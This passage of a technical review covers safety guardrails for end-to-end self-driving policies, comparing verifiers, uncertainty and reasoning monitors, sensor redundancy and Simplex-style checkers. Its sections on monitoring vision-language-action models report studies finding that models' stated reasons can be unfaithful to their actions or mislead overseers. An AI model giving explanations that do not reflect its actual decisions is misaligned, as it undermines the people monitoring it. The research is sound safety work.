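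Recovery planning raises success further but nearly triples the collision rate. Giving the car more manoeuvres is not enough alone. When the system chose among them at random, success fell to 73.0% and collisions rose to 0.210 per route, both worse than with braking only. When the vision-language model could try up to three times, success was 77.3% without feedback on its failed attempts and 83.4% when it received the verifier's reasons for rejecting them.

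In the last row, the simulator supplies the true scene in place of the detector's estimate. The developers conclude that perception is the main remaining bottleneck. That seems a little strong, since a perfect scene removes only about two fifths of the remaining failures. The rest must have other causes, for instance poor forecasts of how other road users will move, gaps in the verifier or a lack of suitable manoeuvres. Tight spaces were a particular problem, and the car often got stuck there after avoiding a collision.

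The results also depended on the verifier's threshold, for which the developers tried six values on 34 of the routes. The strictest value eliminated collisions, but 12 routes timed out and the success rate fell to 64.7%, compared with two timeouts and 88.2% at the chosen value of 0.43. The 34 routes included altered ones, so the choice of threshold was not entirely independent of the test.

Weaker policies gained more from the full system, which raised UniAD's success rate from 32.0% to 69.0% but BridgeDrive's only from 85.0% to 90.3%. BridgeDrive had less room to improve, and the checker also shares most of its detector with BridgeDrive. Either fact could explain the smaller gain, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

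It also cannot separate the benefit of a second network from that of better sensors, because the checker's detector uses two lidars and four radars that SparseDriveV2 lacks. The developers also trained extra modules for pedestrians and static obstacles on about 4,350 CARLA frames, with labels supplied by the simulator, but did not measure what these modules contribute. A detector trained and tested in the same simulator will probably do worse on real streets. Results on NavSafe-∞, a benchmark with photorealistic images, are somewhat reassuring. The system ran there without the extra modules and still raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, though the ride became rougher and the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

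#### Comparison with other guardrails

The developers then put six other guardrails around the same policy, all with the same detector. One applied the RSS safe-distance rules. Two used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the car's motion over the next few seconds; one adjusted only speed, and the other adjusted both speed and steering. Another slowed the car when the policy seemed uncertain. The last two adapted AESOP, in which a language model chooses between driving on and a recovery option when the scene is unusual. This comparison covers 160 routes, each driven once.

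| Guardrail around SparseDriveV2 | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| RSS | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| MPC, speed only | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| MPC, speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AESOP | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

All six alternatives successfully completed fewer routes than the policy with no guardrail. In one example, MPC braked for an obstruction and stayed stopped until time ran out, while *AutoAgent0* steered around it.

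But the comparison puts the safety rules at a disadvantage. An alternative guardrail could replace the policy's plan only if its proposal scored higher with AutoAgent0's verifier, which rewards progress. In one test, RSS called for braking when animals crossed the road, but the policy's plan scored higher and the car later hit them. RSS as Mobileye defined it requires braking in a dangerous situation. The RSS row is therefore weak evidence of how many collisions the real rule would prevent, and the published comparison gives no collision rates.

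#### The delay

The vision-language model is too slow for an emergency. In a timing test, a recovery request took a median of 4.7 seconds with Anthropic's Opus 5, which the main experiments used, and 4.4 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 47 m in 4.7 seconds. In the Fail2Drive tests, the simulator paused until the answer arrived. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its safety gains therefore do not demonstrate protection during an equivalent delay on a real road.

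This problem mainly affects recovery. Scoring a batch of trajectories took about 0.08 seconds and needed no language model, so a car could brake first and wait for a recovery plan while stationary. But SparseDriveV2 itself took a median of 0.4 seconds per plan on the shared test hardware, although the simulation ran as if it replanned 20 times a second. The results support the idea of checking plans against a separate scene description, but nobody has shown this system driving in real time.

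### Monitoring the policy's uncertainty

An uncertainty monitor looks for signs that the policy is out of its depth and needs no list of objects. The one in the comparison above examined how SparseDriveV2 scored its 32 best candidates. If the scores, converted to probabilities $p_i$, are spread evenly, the policy has no clear favourite. Normalised entropy measures that spread:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}p_i\log p_i$$

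It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 1 when all are equally likely. The monitor combined this value with the margin between the top two candidates. It slowed the car after three readings in a row exceeded a threshold set on 40 separate routes.

The result was the lowest success rate in the table, partly because a policy's uncertainty is not a measure of danger. A policy may hesitate between two safe ways around a bin, or confidently drive into a wall that has a photograph of a road on it. In one test with a pedestrian in the lane, the warning never lasted the three readings needed to trigger the monitor, and the car hit the pedestrian. Dropping that requirement would have triggered the monitor sooner, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

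Another approach looks for unfamiliar camera images. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on ordinary driving. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. *Drive the Thoughts* tested two versions on 100 planned trajectories, nine of them unsafe. The better version flagged three of the nine and raised 16 false alarms on the 91 safe plans. The other flagged none. On 15 further unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the two versions flagged one and two. The paper used its own adaptation of an older method, so better monitors of this kind may exist, but they could still miss a bad plan on an ordinary-looking street. Such a monitor may be more useful for slowing the car down early, or for choosing which recordings engineers should study, than for deciding whether a trajectory is safe.

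### Reading concepts inside the planner

Another way to make a policy interpretable is to force its decisions to pass through concepts that people can name. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) does this with a planner from the robotaxi company Motional. Of the methods discussed here, the paper's CW-Net comes closest to routing a policy's decisions through a readable representation.

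The original planner combines the scene with each candidate trajectory to produce an internal code $z_i$, and a final layer rates how humanlike that candidate is. CW-Net replaces the final layer with a classifier $C$, which outputs a value for each concept, such as "close to cyclist", and a new rating layer $R'$:

$$r'_i=R'(C(z_i))$$

The car follows the candidate with the highest $r'_i$. During training, $C$ learns from labelled scenarios, $R'$ learns to choose what the original planner would have chosen, and the rest of the network stays fixed. Driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1%.

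$R'$ receives only the concept values, so they determine the choice. Motional's Momchil Tomov, a co-author, contrasts this in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) with explanations in ordinary language, which may be easy to follow but wrong about why the car acted as it did.

Tests in a real car showed that an accurate explanation of the planner can be an inaccurate description of the road. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before each stop, and the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. A checker that used this concept as its scene description would have applied its rules to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

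Such errors were common. In the 2024 preprint, the concept classifier had a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%, so more than three quarters of its positive outputs were wrong. A concept like "close to cyclist" also doesn't include the cyclist's position or speed, so even a correct detection isn't enough to determine whether a trajectory will hit the cyclist.

The concept names may also not fully explain the decisions. Networks of this general type can suffer from information leakage, in which the model uses information other than the named concepts. Antonio De Santis, who works on the problem, warns in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". That article does not discuss CW-Net, but CW-Net's driving hardly changed even though its concept labels were so often wrong, possibly because the exact numerical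 values carry extra information about the trajectory that the labels do not describe. In that case, the values would still cause the decision, but their names would be a poor guide to what they mean.

In the test most useful for guardrail design, the car always stopped in time for a cyclist, yet the "close to cyclist" value stayed below 1%. Kenny and colleagues found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the person. Motional's rule-based systems overrode the planner and stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the intervention as emergency braking when the car got too close.

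So a guardrail with an explicit scene description prevented a collision that the planner's readable concepts did not. The concepts did alert the safety driver, who then began approaching the cyclist more slowly. In an online study with 120 participants, people who saw the explanations were also less likely to accept the driver's original, mistaken account of what the car was doing. This is good evidence that the explanations can help a Level 2 driver or a test engineer. An automated check could slow the car when perception reports a nearby cyclist but the planner's cyclist concept stays low.

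CW-Net has not yet resolved this question for end-to-end policies, because its planner received a list of objects from a separate perception module. A network that starts from camera images could lose information about the cyclist well before any concept layer.

### Comparing stated reasons with the trajectory

Some newer policies, called vision-language-action models, take in images and text and write a reason before they output a trajectory. For example, NVIDIA's open model Alpamayo 1.5 may write that it will keep its distance from a slow vehicle ahead and then output a 6.4-second trajectory. A monitor can check whether the trajectory matches the text.

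*Drive the Thoughts* first examined whether the text is reliable enough to check against. The researchers judged a third of 150 stated reasons from simulated drives unreliable, usually because they mentioned something that was not there or that the images did not support. Reasons for following a vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases. Reliability was lowest for lane changes, at 16 of 42, although these are where a checker would most benefit from an explanation.

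Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, though most mismatched trajectories were safe.

Detecting a mismatch between a model's stated plan and its trajectory also required a description of the scene. One model wrote that it would nudge left around a bin, and its trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading. The two were consistent, because the road curved right and the car moved left within its lane, but this is only apparent with a map. When the same language models were given the trajectory's position relative to the lane as well as the trajectory itself, their $F_1$ score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from between 0.56 and 0.62 to between 0.65 and 0.82. The monitors still struggled with statements such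 as "keep distance" because the map contained no other vehicles.

The best monitor, which used Opus 5.5, flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. With a smaller model, requiring two alarms in a row reduced false alarms, raising precision from 0.58 to 0.88, but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, while one large language model took 3.75 seconds per check. A model that outputs probabilities instead of text took 0.1 seconds, but it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe plans. The tests also relied on people removing the unreliable reasons by hand, which isn't possible in a moving car.

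#### Whether the reasons are faithful

Even a reason that matches the trajectory may have played no part in producing it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. They used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. Training often improved the trajectories even where the stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving was only weakly linked to better reasoning.

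They describe faithful reasoning as a chain from the observation to a scene description, a justification, a named manoeuvre and finally a trajectory. Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if two parts of this chain are consistent and 0 if they are not. Over a chosen set of pairs $\mathcal{C}$, overall consistency is

$$F=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}R(u,v)$$

so a single contradiction makes $F$ zero. If every decision really passes through the chain, and the consistency judgements are correct, then $F$ must be 1. The reverse does not hold. A model could compute its trajectory directly from the images and write a plausible story alongside it, and $F$ would still be 1.

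A stronger test is to change the model's stated reasons and observe how the car responds. If researchers overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model should turn right. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used interventions of this kind and found that a model's reasons can match its actions without influencing them. ORION's reasons agreed best with its actions, yet changing them had no real effect on its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower on agreement, but its reasons strongly influenced what it did.

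Training can strengthen the connection somewhat. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for giving reasons that fitted the scene and each other. The model scored 4% higher on faithfulness than the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions, and it became 1.6 times as responsive when the researchers edited rare hazards into or out of a scene. These gains should make the text more useful for diagnosis.

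A more important gap for a checker would remain, because an explanation can be faithful to the model's decision but wrong about the road. A model that invents a clear lane can base its decision on that lane, give it as the reason and follow a trajectory consistent with that reason into an obstacle. Of the 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes in *Drive the Thoughts*, five matched their stated reasons. To catch those plans, a checker needs a separate report of what is on the road.

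## Using separate sensors for the checker

A checker with its own perception network can still miss what the policy misses if both use the same cameras or were trained on similar recordings. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) studied such shared errors in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* by training pairs of small image-recognition networks. On handwritten letters, the errors of two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the networks always fail together. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to 0.58, while using different architectures hardly changed it. The exact values will not carry over to driving networks, which are far larger, but they are a good reason not to assume a second camera network will fail independently.

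Lidar and radar can detect an obstacle without recognising it. A camera records patterns of light, and a network has to infer from them what is there and how far away it is. Lidar sends out an infrared pulse and times the reflection. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 m away, even if nothing like it appears in any training set. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures how fast the object is approaching or receding. It usually locates objects less precisely than lidar, but it works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

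Many driving decisions depend on recognizing objects, but *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a car can avoid a stationary obstacle without identifying it, as long as the car knows what ground the obstacle occupies. The paper cites a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the perception system changed its classification of a pedestrian and ignored them as a result. In three other fatal crashes, the cars failed to detect a truck, a white trailer and the crash cushion at the end of a barrier, respectively.

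### How shared causes limit the benefit

Suppose the policy's cameras and the checker's lidar each miss 1 hazard in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same hazard once in 100 million encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximation for when they are not:

$$p_{\text{both}}\approx \rho\,p+p^2$$

Here $p$ is each channel's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If 1% of misses have a shared cause, $\rho$ is about 0.01, and the joint rate is $0.01\times 10^{-4}+10^{-8}$, or about 1 in a million. This is 100 times lower than the miss rate of one channel, but 100 times higher than if the misses were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, close to what the researchers measured between image networks, the joint rate is about 6 in 100,000, so the second channel catches only about 40% of the first channel's misses.

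Low correlation between the channels' misses is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below $p$, engineers need about $3/p$ encounters without a miss. That is 30,000 encounters for a single channel's miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but 300 million for a joint miss rate of 1 in 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that testing each channel separately and multiplying the results saves little data, because proving the correlation low enough to justify the multiplication takes about as much data as testing the joint rate directly.

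They also imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively than their other methods, but not to the level that independence would require. A camera and a lidar differ more than two views of a digit do, so the experiment may understate the benefit of real sensor separation. Several causes can still make both channels fail:

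- Weather: dense fog hides objects from cameras and shortens lidar's range. Radar is less affected, which is a reason to include it.
- Calibration: both channels convert measurements into positions relative to the car. If they share a mounting that a knock has shifted, or a faulty estimate of the car's own motion, both can place an obstacle in the wrong lane.
- Training data: a neural network that reads lidar can have the same gaps as the camera network if both learned from the same drives, or if the camera network produced the lidar labels.
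- Power: one failed supply can switch off both sets of sensors.
- Computer: the isolated partition that Nesti and colleagues use protects the safety monitor if the policy's software crashes or an attacker takes it over, but both stop if the shared chip fails. A second computer would avoid this at a cost in space, weight and power.

### Detecting obstacles by their shape

Perception Simplex tackles the training-data problem by using an obstacle detector that learns nothing. Its developers put the detector, an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering, alongside Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software. The guardrail works as follows:

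1. The detector takes the laser points in one vertical column, starting with the lowest, which it assumes has hit the road.
2. It calculates the slope between each point and the next, $\alpha=\arctan(\Delta z/\Delta x)$, where $\Delta z$ and $\Delta x$ are the differences in height and horizontal distance.
3. On a flat road the slope stays near zero, but on the back of a car it jumps towards 90°. When it changes by more than 10°, the detector marks that point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.
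4. The checker compares these obstacles with the driving software's object list and ignores any that the list already covers.
5. If an obstacle is missing from the list and could collide with the car before the car can stop, the checker applies the emergency brake.

The comparison with the object list reduces needless interventions, but it means that Perception Simplex does not intervene if the driving software detects a deer and drives into it anyway. It also would not have caught TransFuser++'s plan to drive towards a vehicle that the model had detected. A monolithic policy may not produce an object list. Its checker could instead compare the planned trajectory directly with the lidar obstacles, though it would probably brake more often.

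#### What the detector can guarantee

Because the algorithm is simple geometry, the developers could derive which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect. Laser beams spread apart with distance, so obstacles further away must be taller to guarantee detection. For the lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, the minimum height stays below 0.5 m out to 75 m. At that distance, the obstacle must also be at least about 17 cm wide.

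The distance at which detection is certain then sets a maximum safe speed:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL$$

Here $a$ is the car's braking deceleration, $L$ is the delay before it brakes, and $D$ is the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin. In the simulated tests, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a $D$ of only 21 m. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but its 32 beams were too widely spaced to guarantee detection of the 0.75 m-high rear of a car at longer distances. The assumed delay looks too short, since the detector alone took up to 0.038 s in timing tests.

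Bad weather lowers the maximum speed. Using typical absorption values, the developers estimate that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. The simulated lidar's range would then be 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog, for which the formula gives maximum speeds of about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s. A checker that doesn't measure its current range would let the car drive too fast in fog, when the policy's cameras are also likely to perform badly.

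The guarantee has other gaps. Transparent, very dark or highly reflective surfaces may return no usable pulse. The detector also needs a laser point on the road in front of the obstacle, so the roof lidar in the Waymo recordings does not cover the nearest 6.7 m, and other sensors have to. Most importantly, the guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car crossing a junction.

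#### How it performed

The developers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo recordings, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles on a possible collision course. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The developers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two boxes, which left no real misses. Zero misses in 7,565 separate encounters would show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500, and the evidence here is weaker because many of the obstacles were repeated views of the same objects. The test did not count false alarms.

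In simulation, Apollo approached a stopped car that the developers had removed from its object list. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex matched the outcomes of a car that braked from the first moment, which is the best any guardrail could do by braking. Above that speed, it had more collisions than the car that braked from the first moment.

### Letting the checker use the policy's lanes

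Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it can brake for a parked car that the policy would safely pass. Synergistic Simplex, by Bansal and colleagues, adds the lane boundaries that the policy detects. The checker still finds obstacles with lidar, but it brakes only for those in the car's own lane. It releases the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane and ignores obstacles beyond that lane.

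The developers put this system around TransFuser++ in CARLA. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the policy's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the lane | Routes completed with an obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
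| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information prevented most of the needless stops, but errors in it can mislead the checker. Bansal and colleagues analyse what happens when the policy misplaces a lane and misses an obstacle at the same time. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane error alone causes unsafe driving, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker. The risk of unsafe driving is $f_1$ with Perception Simplex, $f_1+f_2f_3(1-f_1)$ with Synergistic Simplex, and $f_1+f_2(1-f_1)$ with no guardrail. With illustrative values of $f_1=0.2$, $f_2=0.5$ and $f_3=0.3$, the risks are 20%, 32% and 60%.

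The safety proof requires that the checker not use anything the policy's obstacle detector depends on, such as shared image processing, because one fault there could affect both. The checker may use lane detection, because neither lane nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. This is a loose standard of independence for an end-to-end policy, since one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, and a single unfamiliar scene could corrupt both. The experiment does not test this, because the developers assumed that lane detection was correct. They also assumed that every sensor worked and that every obstacle was stationary. TransFuser++ already uses lidar, so the results support using a separate detection method more than a separate sensor.

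Synergistic Simplex has a second link, through which the checker sends the obstacle's location to the planner as a constraint so that it can replan before the car brakes. TransFuser++ cannot accept such a constraint, so the developers tested this link in another simulator, nuPlan, with a planner that can. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet shown both links working together in one system, and many end-to-end policies would have to be modified to use the second.

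### Separate channels in commercial cars

Mobileye separates the sensors more thoroughly. Its *True Redundancy* describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each channel builds a complete description of the scene, and the company has built development cars that drive on either one alone. The combined system relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the radar-lidar channel to add safety. Within the camera channel, Mobileye detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating their position from several cameras. Its planned robotaxi service keeps the parallel sensing design, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

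Mobileye says that separating the channels reduces the driving data needed to validate perception from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The reduction comes from testing each channel separately and multiplying the two miss rates, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Using different sensors makes independence more plausible but does not establish it, and the shared causes above could easily account for 1% of misses. A safety case would therefore need evidence of how often the channels fail together, as well as the separate tests.

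Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, separates the processing instead. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's guardrail, called the Collision Avoidance System, uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned trajectory is safe and intervene if it isn't. The Next Web (2026) calls this a power of veto.

According to Zoox's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer*, the system uses raw sensor data and a mixture of geometric algorithms and deep learning to look for near-collisions along the intended path, and must do so with limited computing power. Another advertisement, for the team's director, lists its inputs as lidar, radar, cameras and long-wave infrared, which detects heat. Unlike Perception Simplex, this guardrail checks the trajectory itself, so it could stop the car from driving into an object that the main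 system had detected. But it uses the vehicle's ordinary sensors, so a blocked or misaligned sensor could affect both systems. The deep-learning part may also share gaps in training data with the main system.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a stopped or very slow Zoox car could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. The filing mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that system responds only after contact. A collision checker also needs reliable coverage of the ground right around the car before it lets the car move.

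### Resolving disagreements

With two channels, the simplest rule is to brake if either detects a hazard. The car then misses a hazard only when both channels do, but it brakes for false alarms from either one. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the car then misses any hazard that either channel misses. With a third channel, the car can follow the majority.

The table shows what each rule does when every channel misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 safe situations. The false alarms are independent, and the shared cause affects all channels.

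| Rule | Missed hazards if independent | Missed hazards if 1% share a cause | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two objects | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Brake only if both object | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Brake if two of three object | 3 in 100 million | about 1 in 1 million | 3 in 100 million |

Requiring both to detect a hazard before braking is clearly the wrong choice for a guardrail, because the checker could never overrule a policy that had missed one. Braking if either detects a hazard is safer, but its false alarms matter more than they seem to in the table, because safe situations are much more common than hazards. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each were a separate situation, a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10,000 would mean about seven needless interventions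 an hour.

Majority voting looks best in the table, but it needs a third channel everywhere the car might have to brake. In an older fact sheet, Mobileye planned three types of sensor facing forwards but only two in other directions, partly because lidar cost about ten times as much as radar. A vote was therefore possible only ahead of the car. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, acknowledged in a talk that braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a hazard triples the rate of needless braking (summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*).

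Voting also works only for yes-or-no questions. If three systems place the lane in three different positions, there may be no majority. For such cases, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose Primary-Guardian-Fallback in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The primary system estimates where the lane is, and the guardian decides whether that estimate is valid. If it is not, the car uses the estimate from a third system, the fallback. If each system fails with probability $\epsilon$, the result is wrong only when at least two fail, which happens with probability roughly $3\epsilon^2$. As with the majority rule, this figure assumes that the systems fail independently.

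Designers can also make the car respond more strongly when the evidence is stronger. If only one channel reports an obstacle, the car can release the accelerator, as Synergistic Simplex does for obstacles in the next lane, and brake hard only if the report persists or another channel confirms it. However, a car at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 m for each tenth of a second it waits for confirmation. When the obstacle is already near the car's stopping distance, one credible report should be enough to trigger hard braking.

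### The case for cameras alone

Supporters of camera-only driving, Tesla's approach, argue that extra sensors add errors by contradicting the cameras. If the cameras show a clear road but the radar falsely detects an obstacle, a car that follows the radar will brake needlessly, while a car without radar would avoid this error. They also object to the cost. SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car* reports that Tesla's chief executive has called lidar unnecessary and too expensive.

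The argument about contradictions is correct for needless braking but not for missed hazards. If the cameras miss a stationary lorry and the lidar detects it, removing the lidar removes the disagreement, but the car still heads for the lorry. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects a hazard, a second sensor can only reduce missed hazards. Whether it makes the car safer overall depends on how many needless interventions it adds and how often they cause crashes.

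A second sensor channel could make a fleet safer or more dangerous, depending on how often it intervenes needlessly. As a rough calculation, suppose a fleet meets 10,000 hazards, the cameras miss one, and the second channel has a 99% chance of catching it. Suppose also that 1 in 100 needless interventions leads to a crash of similar severity, for example because the car behind cannot stop. The second channel then prevents 0.99 crashes on average, so it makes the fleet safer if it adds fewer than 99 needless interventions over the same distance. It would cause 0.5 crashes on average if it added 50, and two if it added 200. A noisy radar that can brake the car on its own could therefore do more harm than good, as proponents of camera-only systems argue, while a precise lidar would probably help.

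Comparing companies' crash records cannot settle whether separate sensors help, because Tesla's and Waymo's cars differ in much more than their sensors. A better test would run the second channel without letting it brake, and count its false alarms and the hazards that only it detected.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue against feeding all of a car's sensors into one network, because the network may learn to rely on the sensors that are easiest to learn from and make poor use of the rest. Their proof is limited evidence about real cars, because it uses an artificial example with independent errors and their company sells the alternative. But TransFuser++ did drive into a wall bearing a photograph of a road, even though it had lidar. A separate lidar check would avoid this particular problem, because the policy's training cannot make the checker disregard the lidar.

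A camera-only car can still have a checker that measures shape without recognising objects. Two cameras a known distance apart can locate a surface by triangulation, as Mobileye's camera channel does. The error in a stereo camera's distance estimate grows with the square of the distance, while lidar's grows in proportion to the distance. Such a checker could catch an unfamiliar object the policy failed to recognise, but glare, darkness or a dirty lens could still blind both the checker and the policy.

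## Filtering and rescoring the policy's candidate trajectories

Once the checker has a scene description, the earliest point at which it can act is on the policy's candidate trajectories. It works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes one or more trajectories, typically four to eight seconds long.
2. The checker simulates the car following each one, alongside a forecast of where other road users will be.
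3. It removes every trajectory that collides, leaves the road or breaks another absolute rule.
4. It ranks the trajectories that remain, and the car follows the best one.

A filter performs only the third step. It accepts or rejects each trajectory and leaves the policy's own ranking alone. A rescorer replaces that ranking with its own. If $p_i$ is the policy's preference for trajectory $\tau_i$, $s$ is the scene description, $g$ is 1 for an acceptable trajectory and $S$ is the rescorer's score, the two choices are

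$$\tau_{\text{filter}}=\underset{i\,:\,g(\tau_i,s)=1}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;p_i \qquad\qquad \tau_{\text{rescorer}}=\underset{i}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;S(\tau_i,s)$$

A filter keeps the policy's top-ranked trajectory unless it detects a problem. A rescorer can select a better trajectory than the policy's top-ranked one, but it may also replace that trajectory when it was already safe. Errors in the rescorer's scores therefore affect ordinary driving as well as emergencies.

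### SafetyNet: a filter tested on public roads

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang et al., 2021) added a filter to a neural planner trained on 300 hours of human driving, and tested the combined system on a car in downtown San Francisco. The planner received objects and traffic lights from a separate perception system and lanes from a detailed map, so it was not fully end-to-end. The filter used the same information.

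The planner proposes one trajectory, which must pass three groups of checks. The first covers physical limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The second covers traffic law. The car must not run a red light or stop sign, ignore another driver's right of way or leave the drivable surface. The third checks for overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, and for gaps that are too short in distance or time.

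If any check fails, the system generates a set of simple alternatives that follow the lane while keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It puts these through the same checks and picks the survivor closest to the rejected plan:

$$\tau=\underset{\tau^i}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lVert\bar\tau-\tau^i\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar\tau$ is the planner's trajectory and $\tau^i$ are the acceptable alternatives. The fallback therefore preserves as much of the planned behavior as the rules allow.

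In simulation, the rate of collisions fell by 95%:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the filter and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much slower than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The planner alone was a weak starting point, with a collision about every 11 miles. With the rules added, there was still one every 217 miles, although the count includes any approach within 5 cm of an obstacle or road boundary. The simulation replayed 25-second scenes from recorded drives, and other road users could brake to avoid the simulated car. It also treated the recorded perception output as correct, so a pedestrian the perception system had missed could not cause a collision. The 95% reduction is therefore good evidence that simple rules can catch a planner's bad decisions, but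 it does not account for perception errors.

With the filter on, collisions stayed close to zero even when Vitelli and colleagues used planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. They see the filter as a way to test immature planners safely. The result also means the low collision rate reflects the filter and its fallback more than the planner.

The road test covered a little over 150 miles with human safety drivers, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, we would expect 0.7 collisions over 150 miles, so the drive was far too short to confirm that rate. It showed that the combination could merge, yield to pedestrians and pass parked cars in a busy city.

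In one simulated failure, the planner drove close to the dividing line, which no rule prohibited. An oncoming vehicle then changed speed abruptly, and the fallback could not restore a comfortable distance. Checking only whether a plan is acceptable now can miss this kind of problem. Pek and Althoff's method addresses it by requiring each approved plan to include a verified escape maneuver.

### PDM: ranking a handful of simple plans

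The Predictive Driver Model (PDM) uses rules to generate and rank candidate trajectories. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) introduced it for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. An extended version won the simulator's 2023 planning competition. The basic version, PDM-Closed, is not a neural network, but many later planners borrow its method of scoring trajectories.

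PDM-Closed finds the centre of the lane along its route and combines three sideways offsets (1 m left, none and 1 m right) with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. This gives 15 candidates. Each sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

$$\dot v=a\,\big[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\big]$$

Here $\dot v$ is the car's acceleration. Its maximum is $a$, and it falls as the speed $v$ approaches the target $v_0$ or as the gap $s$ shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed.

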